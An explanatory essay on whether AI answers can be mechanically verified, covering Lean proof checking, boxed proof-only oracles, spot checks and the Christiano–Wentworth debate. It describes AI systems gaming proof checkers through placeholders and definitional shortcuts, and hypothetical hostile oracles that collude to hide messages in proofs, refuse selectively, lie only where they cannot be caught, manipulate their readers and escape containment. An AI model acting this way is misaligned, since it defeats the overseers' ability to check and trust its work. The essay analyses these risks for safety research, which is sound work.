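# Whether the answers that matter most can be checked mechanically

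## What a mechanical check is and which answers have one

A mechanical check is a fixed procedure that accepts or rejects an answer without anyone's judgement and without trust in whoever produced it. For example, if somebody claims to have found the two 1,000-digit prime numbers whose product is a given number, a computer can multiply the two candidates and compare the result with that number in a split second. Finding the primes is practically impossible, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out, and the security of the internet depends on this difference in difficulty.

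Such checks matter in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because people may want answers from machines that they have no good reason to trust. The simplest such machine is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined how people might control and use one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle can still be dangerous, because its answers affect the world through the people who read them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke argued that a sufficiently knowledgeable oracle could plausibly trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. If a mechanical check can settle whether an answer is right, the reader doesn't need to judge the machine's motives or competence. Some early proposals therefore allowed a boxed oracle to output only proofs.

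The objection to relying on mechanical checks is that the answers people most need from a powerful AI can't be checked this way. Nobody knows of a mechanical procedure that accepts or rejects a government's choice of policy, a strategy, a view about what to value, or the claim that the next AI is safe to run.

### Proofs and proof checkers

In everyday mathematics, a proof is an argument that convinces other mathematicians. A formal proof is, more strictly, a finite list of statements, each of which is an assumption or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. Because the rules are fixed, a program called a proof assistant can check the proof.

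Lean is a modern example. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes it, a person writing a proof gives Lean short instructions called tactics, Lean turns them into a single program containing every step, and a small component called the kernel checks that the program follows the rules of logic. To prove that *a* is at most *c*, the program might apply the rule of transitivity to a proof that *a* is at most *b* and a proof that *b* is at most *c*. If either proof is missing, that step fails and Lean rejects the whole proof.

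Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) present the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and consider it a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that a proof that passes the checker and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews any of the proofs and trust rests "never on the model that produced the proof". The project also applies mechanical checking to computer hardware. It uses Lean for the step from the specification to the first design files, and other programs for later steps, which test whether two descriptions of a circuit are equivalent.

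The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in isolation and compares the theorem with a version the user wrote down beforehand. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the code of the kernel and the tool, the isolation, and their own statement of the theorem.

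That last item differs from the rest because better software does not remove the problem. The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant by it. A correct proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless, as *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) puts it. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a case from kinetic theory in which a human reader caught that a statement Lean had accepted held only trivially, because a class of objects it referred to contained only the zero function.

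AI systems also produce such gaps when they look for the easiest way past the checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira report two counts from other studies. In one, an audit threw out 19 of 44 proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. In the other, 34 of 71 tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. The placeholder is easy to find, since Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. The shortcut does not appear on that list, because it changes what the statement means and leaves the proof valid. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so reading them is much less work than checking the proof would be, but it does take judgement. So does deciding whether the theorem was worth proving, which *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) also leaves to the human reader.

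### Four grades of checking

Most answers have no formal procedure behind them, but they still differ in how well they can be checked. Checks fall into four rough grades, based on how much accepting an answer depends on someone's judgement and whether an error would ever be discovered.

At the top are formal procedures. Proofs belong here, and so do solved equations. Students of differential equations learn techniques that can look like guesswork, but they can put the proposed solution back into the equation and see whether it works. Some optimisation problems come with a certificate, a piece of extra data showing that no better solution exists, so that a phone could verify what a large computer found. A formal procedure need not be quick, though. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum often takes as much work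 as computing it. (How the cost of checking an answer compares with the cost of finding it is a question with a theory of its own.)

The next case is measurement by proxy, which means measuring one thing in place of a property that people cannot measure directly. For example, a programmer uses a test suite to run software on a set of inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A benchmark similarly scores an AI model on a set of tasks. Running a test suite takes no judgement, so it is a complete mechanical check of the claim that the program passes those tests. But somebody has to judge how well the tests support the broader claim that the program works.

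A post on the forum LessWrong, *benchmarking real work*, argues that benchmarks overstate what AI models can do, because tasks that are easy to score also make good training material. As support, it offers only the anecdotal observation that models seem to do worse when people grade the work by hand. It suggests, as one alternative, asking a software project's maintainers whether they would accept the AI's code. That may well be a better measure, but it relies on expert judgement instead of a mechanical check.

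Expert judgement is less worrying where later evidence corrects it. Anybody can propose a new diet in a sentence, but it takes years to find out whether the diet does people good. Until then experts have to judge, and their judgement is often poor. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts.

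*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, illustrates this point with the luminiferous aether. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through this medium. Correcting the mistake took decades, and physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The paper notes that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. The results of large replication projects are loosely consistent with this. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics.

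The weakest grade is expert judgement that experience never corrects, or corrects too late. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a funder who asks an oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. The funder pays for the recommended project and it does fairly well, but nobody can say whether the answer was right because nobody funded the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to fund a second project at random and reward the oracle according to how much better its own choice did. This provides some experience for the price of a second grant, although they allow that the comparison between the two projects may still be entirely subjective. A country or company cannot use this remedy for a choice it makes only once. In other cases, experience shows who was right, but only after the damage, as when engineers declare a dam sound and it bursts.

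A single project, such as a new bridge, can involve all of these grades. The load calculation is a formal procedure. Given the dimensions, materials and expected loads, fixed formulas determine whether the stress in each part stays below its limit, and anyone can rerun them. The stress test is a proxy. Engineers park heavy lorries on the finished deck and measure how far it sags, then use that afternoon's result to judge how the bridge will hold up under decades of traffic, wind and rust. The traffic forecast is a judgement that experience corrects, since a roadside counter will show in ten years how accurate it was.

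Whether the town should build the bridge at all is harder to check. After ten years the town knows what the bridge did for it, but not what a hospital would have done for the same money. Even if it knew both, people would still disagree about how to weigh a shorter drive to work against a spoiled stretch of river.

These parts also depend on each other. The load calculation uses expected loads, which come partly from the traffic forecast. If the forecast is wrong, even a flawless calculation gives a bridge designed for the wrong traffic. Checking the calculation is still worthwhile because nobody then has to trust the engineer's arithmetic, but it doesn't make the rest of the project equally certain.

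### A strong and a weak form of the objection

People who say that the important answers cannot be checked mechanically may mean the strong claim that no important answer has a mechanical check, or the weaker claim that important answers contain a part that has none.

A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and the load calculation looks like one, because people die when it is wrong. A defender could reply that the important question was whether to build the bridge, but reclassifying every checkable answer as unimportant would make the strong form true by definition. To avoid this, the strong form needs a standard of importance that does not mention checking, such as how much harm a wrong answer would do or how much people would give for a right one.

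The weak form is much harder to refute. Taken literally, it is close to trivial, since somebody still has to read the theorem even when there is a Lean proof. How much it matters depends on how large and difficult the unchecked part is. A mechanical check settles most of the question if all that remains is half a page of definitions that a competent reader can go through in an hour, but it settles very little if what remains is the whole question of whether a policy is wise.

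Evidence about AI and checking therefore has to be weighed against both forms. Examples of important answers that pass a mechanical check would count against the strong form but not the weak one. Evidence may also show how well people handle the part that no procedure covers, which determines how much the weak form matters.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

An answer can be usable even if it has no mechanical check. Almost anyone can recognize a photograph of a bus, though it is hard to write down exactly what makes it one. For this reason, Bowkis and colleagues, following a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Jan Leike, sort tasks by how well people can judge the results. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a result meets them. Their examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria,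 and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Recognizing the bus is a fuzzy task, but people can easily supervise it.

A hard-to-supervise task is one on which human judgement of the result is systematically flawed, meaning that the errors tend to lean the same way. A second opinion therefore often repeats the mistake of the first, as a second physicist's opinion about the aether would have done in 1870. The objection is strongest for tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

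Much of the recent dispute concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. One leading proposal is to hand more and more of this work to AI systems. Parts of it are crisp, such as the code for an experiment. Much of the rest relies on proxies, because developers cannot safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Instead, they test its honesty on prepared questions, or try a technique on a weaker model first. Somebody then has to judge what those results imply about how the real system will behave in use, and Bowkis and colleagues regard this judgement as both fuzzy and hard to supervise. If it is wrong, the error may come to light only after the system is in use. They argue that research on making models more capable mostly avoids this problem because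 its targets are generally easy to measure, so developers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again.

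## Early arguments about oracles that may only output proofs

The suspicion that nobody can check the most useful answers is older than the dispute about alignment research. It developed around 2010 on LessWrong, where people discussed what they could safely get from a possibly hostile AI far cleverer than themselves. One proposal was a proof-only oracle, whose output counts only if a proof checker accepts it. Much of the argument that followed was about whether such an oracle would be useful.

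### A hostile genie and a filter

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, posted on 20 December 2010, Paul Christiano imagined the AI as a genie in a bottle. The genie is more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy civilization. It can speak only through a filter that its owner controls. Above all, it wants to leave for another world, where it can no longer affect people, and the owner's only leverage is the power to release it or destroy it. The owner can also conjure new genies at will. The genie represents a program that cares only whether someone presses its reward button before its punishment button. Christiano thought such a program would be much easier to build than an AI with good intentions.

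The owner gives the genie only problems whose solutions a program can test. One of Christiano's examples is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers. The other is a physical theory that accounts for many unexplained measurements.

The simplest filter would pass every message that meets the tests. Christiano rejected it because a valid proof can still contain a threat or a trick aimed at its reader, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI. The tests guarantee that an answer is correct, but a hostile genie could still choose the most harmful correct answer.

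His filter therefore withholds the solution and reports to the owner only whether the genie found one, which is a single bit. The genie has ten minutes, and the filter reports exactly when they end, so the genie can't signal anything through its timing.

Some readers doubted that anyone could build a filter that a superior mind could not break. One argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem ruled out such a filter. Others replied that the theorem limits programs that search for proofs, since in any sufficiently strong and consistent system some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof. A checker only goes through the proof it receives.

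Single-bit answers are enough to recover a whole proof without letting any genie pick it. Suppose the shortest proof any genie can find is 1001. The owner asks for a proof of length 1, gets a no, and destroys the genie. New genies fail at lengths 2 and 3. At length 4 the filter reports a yes, and the owner releases that genie. The owner then asks further genies whether there is a proof of length 4 that begins with 0 (no), 1 (yes), 10 (yes), 100 (yes), 1000 (no), and 1001 (yes).

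This method takes up to two questions per bit, so a proof a trillion bits long could need two trillion questions. Christiano mentioned a faster method that needs about 80. The filter first finds the length of the shortest proof by repeatedly asking whether a proof exists below a given length. This takes about 40 questions, because halving a trillion about 40 times brings it down to one. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which half of all possible strings meet. If there are *N* valid proofs of the shortest length, *k* conditions leave about *N*/2<sup>*k*</sup> of them. The right value of *k* is no larger than the length of the proof in bits, so another 40 or so questions will find one that leaves about a single proof. For the last question the filter lets the complete message out, which is safe if only one message can pass. If several proofs share the shortest length, the owner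 gets a random one instead of the first in alphabetical order, but the genie still cannot choose which.

### Why the scheme fails, and what it left open

The scheme depends on the genies' honesty. A genie can't get a yes without giving the filter a valid proof, so it can lie only by withholding a proof it has. Doing so leads to its destruction, which it wants to avoid above all else. Christiano therefore concluded that each genie would produce a proof whenever it could.

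His critics answered that the genies might act together. If every genie stays silent unless the proof carries a particular hidden message, the search ends at a proof containing that message. The proof is valid, and the owner can't tell that the genies passed over a shorter, harmless one. Some genies die for this, but the message might help a later AI escape and serve all the genies' goals. They wouldn't need to communicate, because good enough reasoners in the same position can predict one another.

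Christiano first replied that a genie which cares only about its own release has nothing to gain from such a pact. He then added a note conceding that nobody could prove a theorem about what a rational agent will do, and later wrote in a second note, "This scheme doesn't work at all." He credited two LessWrong users, Wei Dai and cousin_it, with the decisive remarks.

The failure removes Christiano's guarantee that a hostile machine had no influence over which correct answer its owner received, but the mechanical check still works, since every proof the machine releases is still a proof. Another passage in his post is more relevant to whether checkable answers are the important ones. He wrote that it wasn't clear whether such answers would be enough to build a friendly AI, meaning one whose goals make it safe for humanity, but he strongly suspected that they would make the task far easier.

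His preceding post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, describes a way to run a dangerous program in encrypted form, so that its computations have no detectable effect on the outside world. Inside the box, an automatic arbiter examines any new AI the program designs and lets that AI send a message out only if the AI is certifiably friendly. Christiano was ready to defend the encryption against any objection, but he called the friendliness test the weak point.

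The first commenter thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to certify an AI from a hostile designer before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that critics underestimated how much it helps to have a superintelligence write the proof. He granted, however, that somebody would first need a formal language for defining friendliness, and that this might be as hard as the original problem. People would have to state a theorem about friendliness before a machine could prove it.

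Another commenter considered automatic certification hopeless and suggested that the AI write a textbook on friendliness instead, remarking sarcastically that people are hard to fool. A textbook can explain ideas that nobody has formalised, but people would have to read and judge it, which the filter was meant to make unnecessary.

### What a theorem prover cannot tell anyone

The complaint that such a machine would be little use came up soon afterwards in *The Friendly AI Game*, a LessWrong thread under way by March 2011. Participants proposed goals for an AI, and others explained how each goal would lead to disaster. Cousin_it proposed an AI that lives in a simulated universe, believes that no other universe exists, and writes the answer to a formally specified question at an agreed spot.

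Kaj Sotala, another participant, replied that this could be a very good theorem prover but would have no information about the world. It couldn't determine how best to make a lot of money, or translate a book from English into Finnish in a way a native speaker would consider good. It also couldn't describe the "CEV of humanity", where CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, or what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Wei Dai asked why anyone would use a simulated universe when a plain theorem prover could answer the same formal questions.

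Sotala attributed the problem to missing knowledge, but that is only part of it. The owner can include facts in a question, as in Christiano's example of a physical theory, where the measurements are part of the test. An oracle that had read every book in Finnish might well translate beautifully, but a native speaker would still have to judge the result. The owner can eventually judge advice on making money by checking the bank balance. For an account of what humanity would want on reflection, there is no ready judge and no later event that would expose a mistake, so giving the oracle more knowledge would not help the reader check its answer.

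### Yudkowsky's dialogue

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest early case that a proof-only oracle would be useless, in a dialogue for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The dialogue is undated, but it uses the name MIRI, which the institute adopted in 2013, and it was online by August 2022, when the LessWrong post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* referred to the dialogue's subject by name. Yudkowsky never finished it, and the text ends at the heading of an empty list.

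Alice and Bob discuss a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for the flaw in the idea.

Bob first argues that if the machine's builders get its goals wrong, it may pursue something other than answering questions. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* had similarly warned that a powerful process without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Bob adds that Alice is giving up some protection, because an AI that acts in the world could stop other people's AIs from becoming dangerous. An AI that only answers questions could do this only if someone asked it how to build a machine that acts, and then it would be as useful as that machine and no safer.

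Alice then moves the oracle to a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link. Bob worries that it could influence the radio waves through the currents in its circuits. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate the person who reads its answers. She keeps it ignorant of humans, but he thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits and fixes when it arrives.

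Once the oracle can hardly say anything, Bob asks what use it could be. Alice replies that they could ask it which of two policies is better for getting the world through the danger from AI. The answer fits into one bit and might be more valuable than a library, but Alice has no way to check it. Bob points out that a hostile oracle could choose its answers to steer the world towards a future AI that shares its aims, and restricting how much it can say does nothing to prevent this.

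Alice's last restriction removes the need for trust. People choose the theorems beforehand, the oracle supplies proofs, and a verifier outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob grants that this complete system "might actually work" but calls it useless.

Alice says that they could ask the oracle about the Riemann hypothesis, and that it could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob doesn't dispute this, but he asks how it would save the world. He says that MIRI's researchers very rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove without also knowing whether it follows from the axioms, and that this has basically never lasted more than about a week. If the oracle had been available from the beginning, he argues, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work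 is thinking up the theorems.

This testimony is about one unusual research group. MIRI's theorists studied, for example, how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself, and in such work most of the discovery may be finding the right definition. In other fields, people know what they want proved. A chip designer with a written specification needs exactly the kind of proof the oracle offers, and a correct chip is worth a lot of money.

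Even for MIRI, Bob's estimate is probably too low, because it counts the time the group spent waiting for proofs but leaves out the work nobody started because the proofs looked too hard. Getting proofs easily would also help researchers think up theorems. A researcher with six candidate definitions of a trustworthy agent could ask the oracle whether each has some absurd consequence, and drop those it proves do. But when the oracle returns a 0, the researcher can't tell whether no proof exists, the oracle failed to find one, or it withheld one. Proofs also can't show that the surviving definition captures what people mean by trustworthy.

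To fill this gap, Alice suggests that the oracle could propose theorems as well. It might, for instance, show the form of a "tiling agent", an AI that can build successors without losing its goals along the way. Bob answers that this gives the oracle back a rich channel, since it could now propose a framework for AI with a deadly trick hidden in it, along with a valid proof. His worry is reasonable if the oracle is hostile, because a checker accepts a sound proof of a badly chosen statement, and people already miss such flaws when nobody has planted them. However, the argument doesn't require one machine to do both jobs. People, or a weaker system that they have better grounds to trust, could suggest the theorems and leave the hostile oracle to prove them. Progress would then depend on how good those suggestions were, which brings back Bob's complaint in a milder form.

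The strong form of the objection needs a standard of importance that doesn't mention checking, and the dialogue provides one. For Bob, an answer matters if it is pivotal, meaning that it would by itself get the world out of danger from AI. By that standard he can concede that the oracle could deliver two centuries of mathematics and still call it useless. Someone who doesn't expect a single decisive act to end the danger has no reason to use such a demanding standard, and would consider decades of progress in several fields very important.

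### Checking a sample of the answers

Bob allows only two kinds of oracle, one whose every answer passes a checker and one that people have to trust blindly. Researchers at Oxford had considered spot checks, which fall between the two. Armstrong and colleagues concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes how spot checks would work. People ask only questions that they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random sample of, say, a thousand answers exhaustively. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could tell which questions were tests might behave well on those alone.

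If one in a hundred of an oracle's answers were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no errors only about once in 23,000 tries. But if an oracle gave a million answers and lied in one of them, the same audit would miss the lie 999 times out of 1,000. Spot checks can show that an oracle is mostly reliable, which is enough when a wrong answer does little harm, but they are much less reassuring when a single well-timed lie could do serious harm.

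Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He recommended asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, with mathematical proof as the clearest case. Where verification is laborious, he suggested checking answers at random to save work. He noted that this cannot make answers trustworthy if people are unable to check them at all, because a deceitful oracle may tell the truth only where it believes they could catch it lying.

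Bostrom still saw a use for an untrustworthy oracle. People could show it a design for a supposedly safe AI and ask whether it can point out a serious flaw in twenty words or less. They may well recognise a flaw that they would never have found themselves. The answer gives them something definite to examine, even without a proof checker. They learn almost nothing if the oracle reports that the design is fine.

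The companion paper also proposes asking the same question of several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one, so each may do best to tell the truth. This incentive holds only as long as the oracles can't predict each other's answers, and people would have to rely on that in exactly the cases where they can't check the answer themselves. The same difficulty made Christiano's scheme fail.

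### The argument returns in 2022

In 2022 Yudkowsky restated his view in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can handle most intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. He argued that whoever first builds a safe AGI must use it for a pivotal act, something large enough to prevent everyone else from building an unsafe one. He thought a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak for this, and compared it to a sponge, which is safe but doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later.

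In points 29 and 30 of the list, Yudkowsky argues that checking the machine's answers won't help. Point 29 is that an AGI's outputs take effect through a huge real world that people only partly understand, so nobody can tell by inspecting an output whether its effects will be good. Point 30 is that any pivotal act people can't already carry out must rely on something the AI has worked out and they haven't, so they aren't able to trace all the results of its plan. He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check and then safely use. Elsewhere in the list he compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out.

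Taken alone, point 30 would also rule out checking some answers that are easy to check. A machine could find the prime factors of a huge number that people had not worked out, yet one multiplication would check them. Christiano objected more generally in a reply that year that verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. The argument therefore depends mainly on point 29. Unlike the correctness of the factors, the quality of a plan depends on what happens in the world.

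Yudkowsky also asks for an understanding of all the plan's effects, which nobody has for a new bridge or drug either. He does so because he assumes the planner may be hostile. A partial inspection catches a good share of an honest engineer's mistakes, but a hostile planner would put the harm in whatever part the inspectors can't follow.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, published on 21 August 2022, responded directly to the list. It proposes returning to the boxed oracle and making it much more powerful with interactive proofs, in which a checker asks an untrusted prover randomly chosen questions. The oracle could then also prove negative answers, such as that no shorter proof exists.

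The post's method requires a separate proof for a "no", so a silent oracle gives no answer. This fixes a weakness in Christiano's 2010 scheme, where the owner had to treat silence as a "no". One commenter had pointed out that this let the genie choose some of the bits. With the new method, the owner can ask for the alphabetically first of the shortest solutions, and only one message qualifies. The post notes that it is unclear how much extra work the method would require of the oracle.

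The post then goes through possible uses and rates each by whether it could work and whether it would be pivotal.

| Use of the oracle | Could it work? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security holes, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
| Finding AI designs that people can understand from the inside | Unclear | Maybe |
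| Designing nanotechnology, meaning machines built molecule by molecule | Unclear | Clearly |

The uses that would pretty clearly work are probably not pivotal, and it is unclear whether the one clearly pivotal use would work at all. These are one person's rough guesses, but that person was trying to prove Yudkowsky wrong. The main obstacle, also noted in the post, is that nobody has mathematically defined the questions people want answered.

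It describes another problem as potentially fatal. An oracle that can't lie can still refuse to answer, and it might refuse selectively to steer its owners away from some plans and towards the one it prefers. They could switch to another AI if they suspected this, but they would first need to know how hard each question was. They could also fix the whole sequence of questions in advance, with a rule for every possible reply, but that would require a complete strategy for the pivotal act, and they want the oracle largely because they don't have one.

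In the comments, one reader objected that a single bit would show only that a problem has a solution. If the oracle proved that some nanomachine met its specification, people would know that such a machine was possible but not how to build it. Another comment answered that repeated questions can extract the whole design, much as in Christiano's search. That reply is correct, provided somebody has written the specification. Chemistry follows mathematical laws, so it may be possible to describe what the machine should do. But the specification would also have to exclude everything the machine must not do once it is released, because the checker will accept any design that meets the stated conditions. Christiano had warned of this danger in 2010, writing that even if no genie has any influence over the answer, its owner is in trouble if almost every cure for cancer also happens to wipe out humanity.

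## What theory says about checking an answer and finding one

Christiano's 2022 objection to Yudkowsky relied on the general claim that checking work is much easier than producing it. Theoretical computer science has an exact version of this claim for one class of questions. Much of the later dispute has been about whether anything similar is true of other questions.

### Questions whose answers are easy to check

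Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some fast method can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a fast method can check. For example, whether a statement has a formal proof of a given length is an NP question, and the proof is the witness.

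A proof 100 bits long is a string of 100 zeros and ones, so there are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, candidates. Suppose checking one takes about 100 steps. A computer that checked a trillion candidates every second would still need about 40 billion years to check them all, roughly three times the age of the universe. Doubling the proof's length to 200 bits roughly doubles the time each check takes, but it squares the number of candidates.

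A search doesn't always have to try every candidate. A road map contains an astronomical number of routes between two distant towns, but a phone finds the shortest one in a moment because it can skip nearly all of them. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some questions in NP have no such shortcut. No one has proved this, and it concerns only the hardest questions in NP.

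NP requires a witness only when the answer is "yes", as the programming newsletter Computer Things points out. Suppose the question is whether some of the 200 numbers on a list add up to exactly one million. If some do, listing them proves it, and a child with a calculator can check the sum, but there may be no comparable proof that none do. Safety questions are often similar, since a single flaw proves that a design is unsafe, but there may be no such evidence to show that it has no flaws.

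### Christiano's claim and Wentworth's replies

Christiano made his claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He appealed to experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

When a reader asked for examples, Christiano started with fields he had worked in. He said a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. In machine learning, a paper rarely contains enough data to judge its result, but other researchers can repeat the experiment or inspect the code. He also thought it was easier to see that general relativity explains the known measurements than to invent the theory, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. He expected ideas in philosophy and alignment to be easier to judge than to produce too, but granted that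 the evidence there is less objective.

Several of these examples give the checker a lot of help. Christiano assumes that the person judging a program can use it, read clear explanations of how it works, and run good tests its author has supplied. Even experts with plenty of time can miss a flaw. Another reader mentioned Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which mathematicians generally accepted for eleven years before someone refuted it.

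In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. NP by definition contains only questions whose answers are easy to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore implies nothing about other questions, though people who think about P and NP often conclude that checking is easier in general. Wentworth suspected that everyday experience misleads people in a similar way, because work that is easy to check is also the easiest to outsource.

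His counterexample was that writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, while deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general. A program that prints one word and ends is enough for the first task. Alan Turing proved that the second is impossible by contradiction. If a program could always decide, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong either way. Running a program and waiting doesn't settle the matter either, because, as *The Halting Problem* explains, a program that is still running may or may not stop later. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives the example that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its output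 is always the square of its input.

Christiano replied with the example of someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.000001 inches. Deciding whether it qualifies would take very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one if they can't tell whether it halts.

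The customer can also ask for evidence. If the programmer states that the program stops within a million steps, the customer can run it for a million steps and see. One commenter gave the example of a product of two large primes, which is easy to make but hard to recognise as such unless the sender includes the primes. Another commenter pointed out that checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question never has to be harder than solving it, because the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the question from scratch. This rule does not apply to Wentworth's example, which compares writing one program of one's own choice with judging every program that anyone might write.

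Wentworth thought this was the right comparison when the producer may be hostile. An adversary looks for a case that the customer will confidently accept, not a borderline pile of sand. He added that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if the penalty for missing an error were death. Christiano answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud was enough for delegating work to AI.

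Like Bostrom, Christiano proposed using AI to find flaws that people could then recognise. An attacker only needs to hide a security hole in one part of a large program, while the defender has to check all of it, but people can usually see the hole once another AI points to it. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He asked for examples where recognising a flaw took a lot of time or expertise even after it was pointed out.

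Wentworth considered the lack of such examples weak evidence, since people would usually fail to notice them. He cited unreliable juries as a sign that ordinary people often can't follow a lawyer who correctly points out a mistake. Another commenter objected that juries may simply receive poor instructions or ignore them. Christiano's better answer was that people can look at cases where the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice says a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in.

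As with Bostrom's oracle, this helps only when there is a flaw to find. One reader asked what happens when the AI, after many rounds of fixes, reports no more problems and people have to decide whether to believe it. Christiano didn't answer in the thread.

In his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers the keyboard, chair, refrigerator and other goods in his house. He believes that if he researched almost any of them in depth, he would find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. For instance, a badly placed screen gives him a sore neck only hours later, so he doesn't connect the two. Buyers don't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem with alignment research delegated to AI.

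Some readers replied that he had changed the claim. They held that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. A refrigerator with a hidden fault is a counterexample only if building a better refrigerator would have been easier than finding the fault. Christiano had made the same distinction in the earlier thread, where he said the question was whether verification is "hard relative to generation". Others pointed out that they could tell a water bottle was watertight without being able to make one.

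Wentworth answered that a relative advantage may not be enough. If people's survival depends on a property of an AI that they can't check, such as whether it is strategically deceiving them, they can't safely hand over the job of making it safe, even if they can easily check its other properties.

Wentworth has shown that the theory of NP doesn't support the general claim. Christiano's case doesn't depend on that theory, because he argued from experience and because people who delegate work can choose the tasks and refuse answers they don't understand. That protects them as long as they notice when they don't understand. Kempe's readers didn't notice, and people with badly placed screens don't either. Neither Christiano nor Wentworth measured how often people fail to notice in research, so we can't tell from their examples how well delegation would work there.

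### Checks that sometimes accept bad answers

The damage a checker does by accepting bad answers depends on how common good answers are. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 answers, of which 100 are good, and a checker accepts 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It accepts 95 good answers and 495 bad ones, so only 16% of the answers it accepts are good.

The table shows what happens if the checker still accepts 95% of good answers but a different share of bad ones.

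| Share of bad answers accepted | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | Good share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95 | 4,950 | 2% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |

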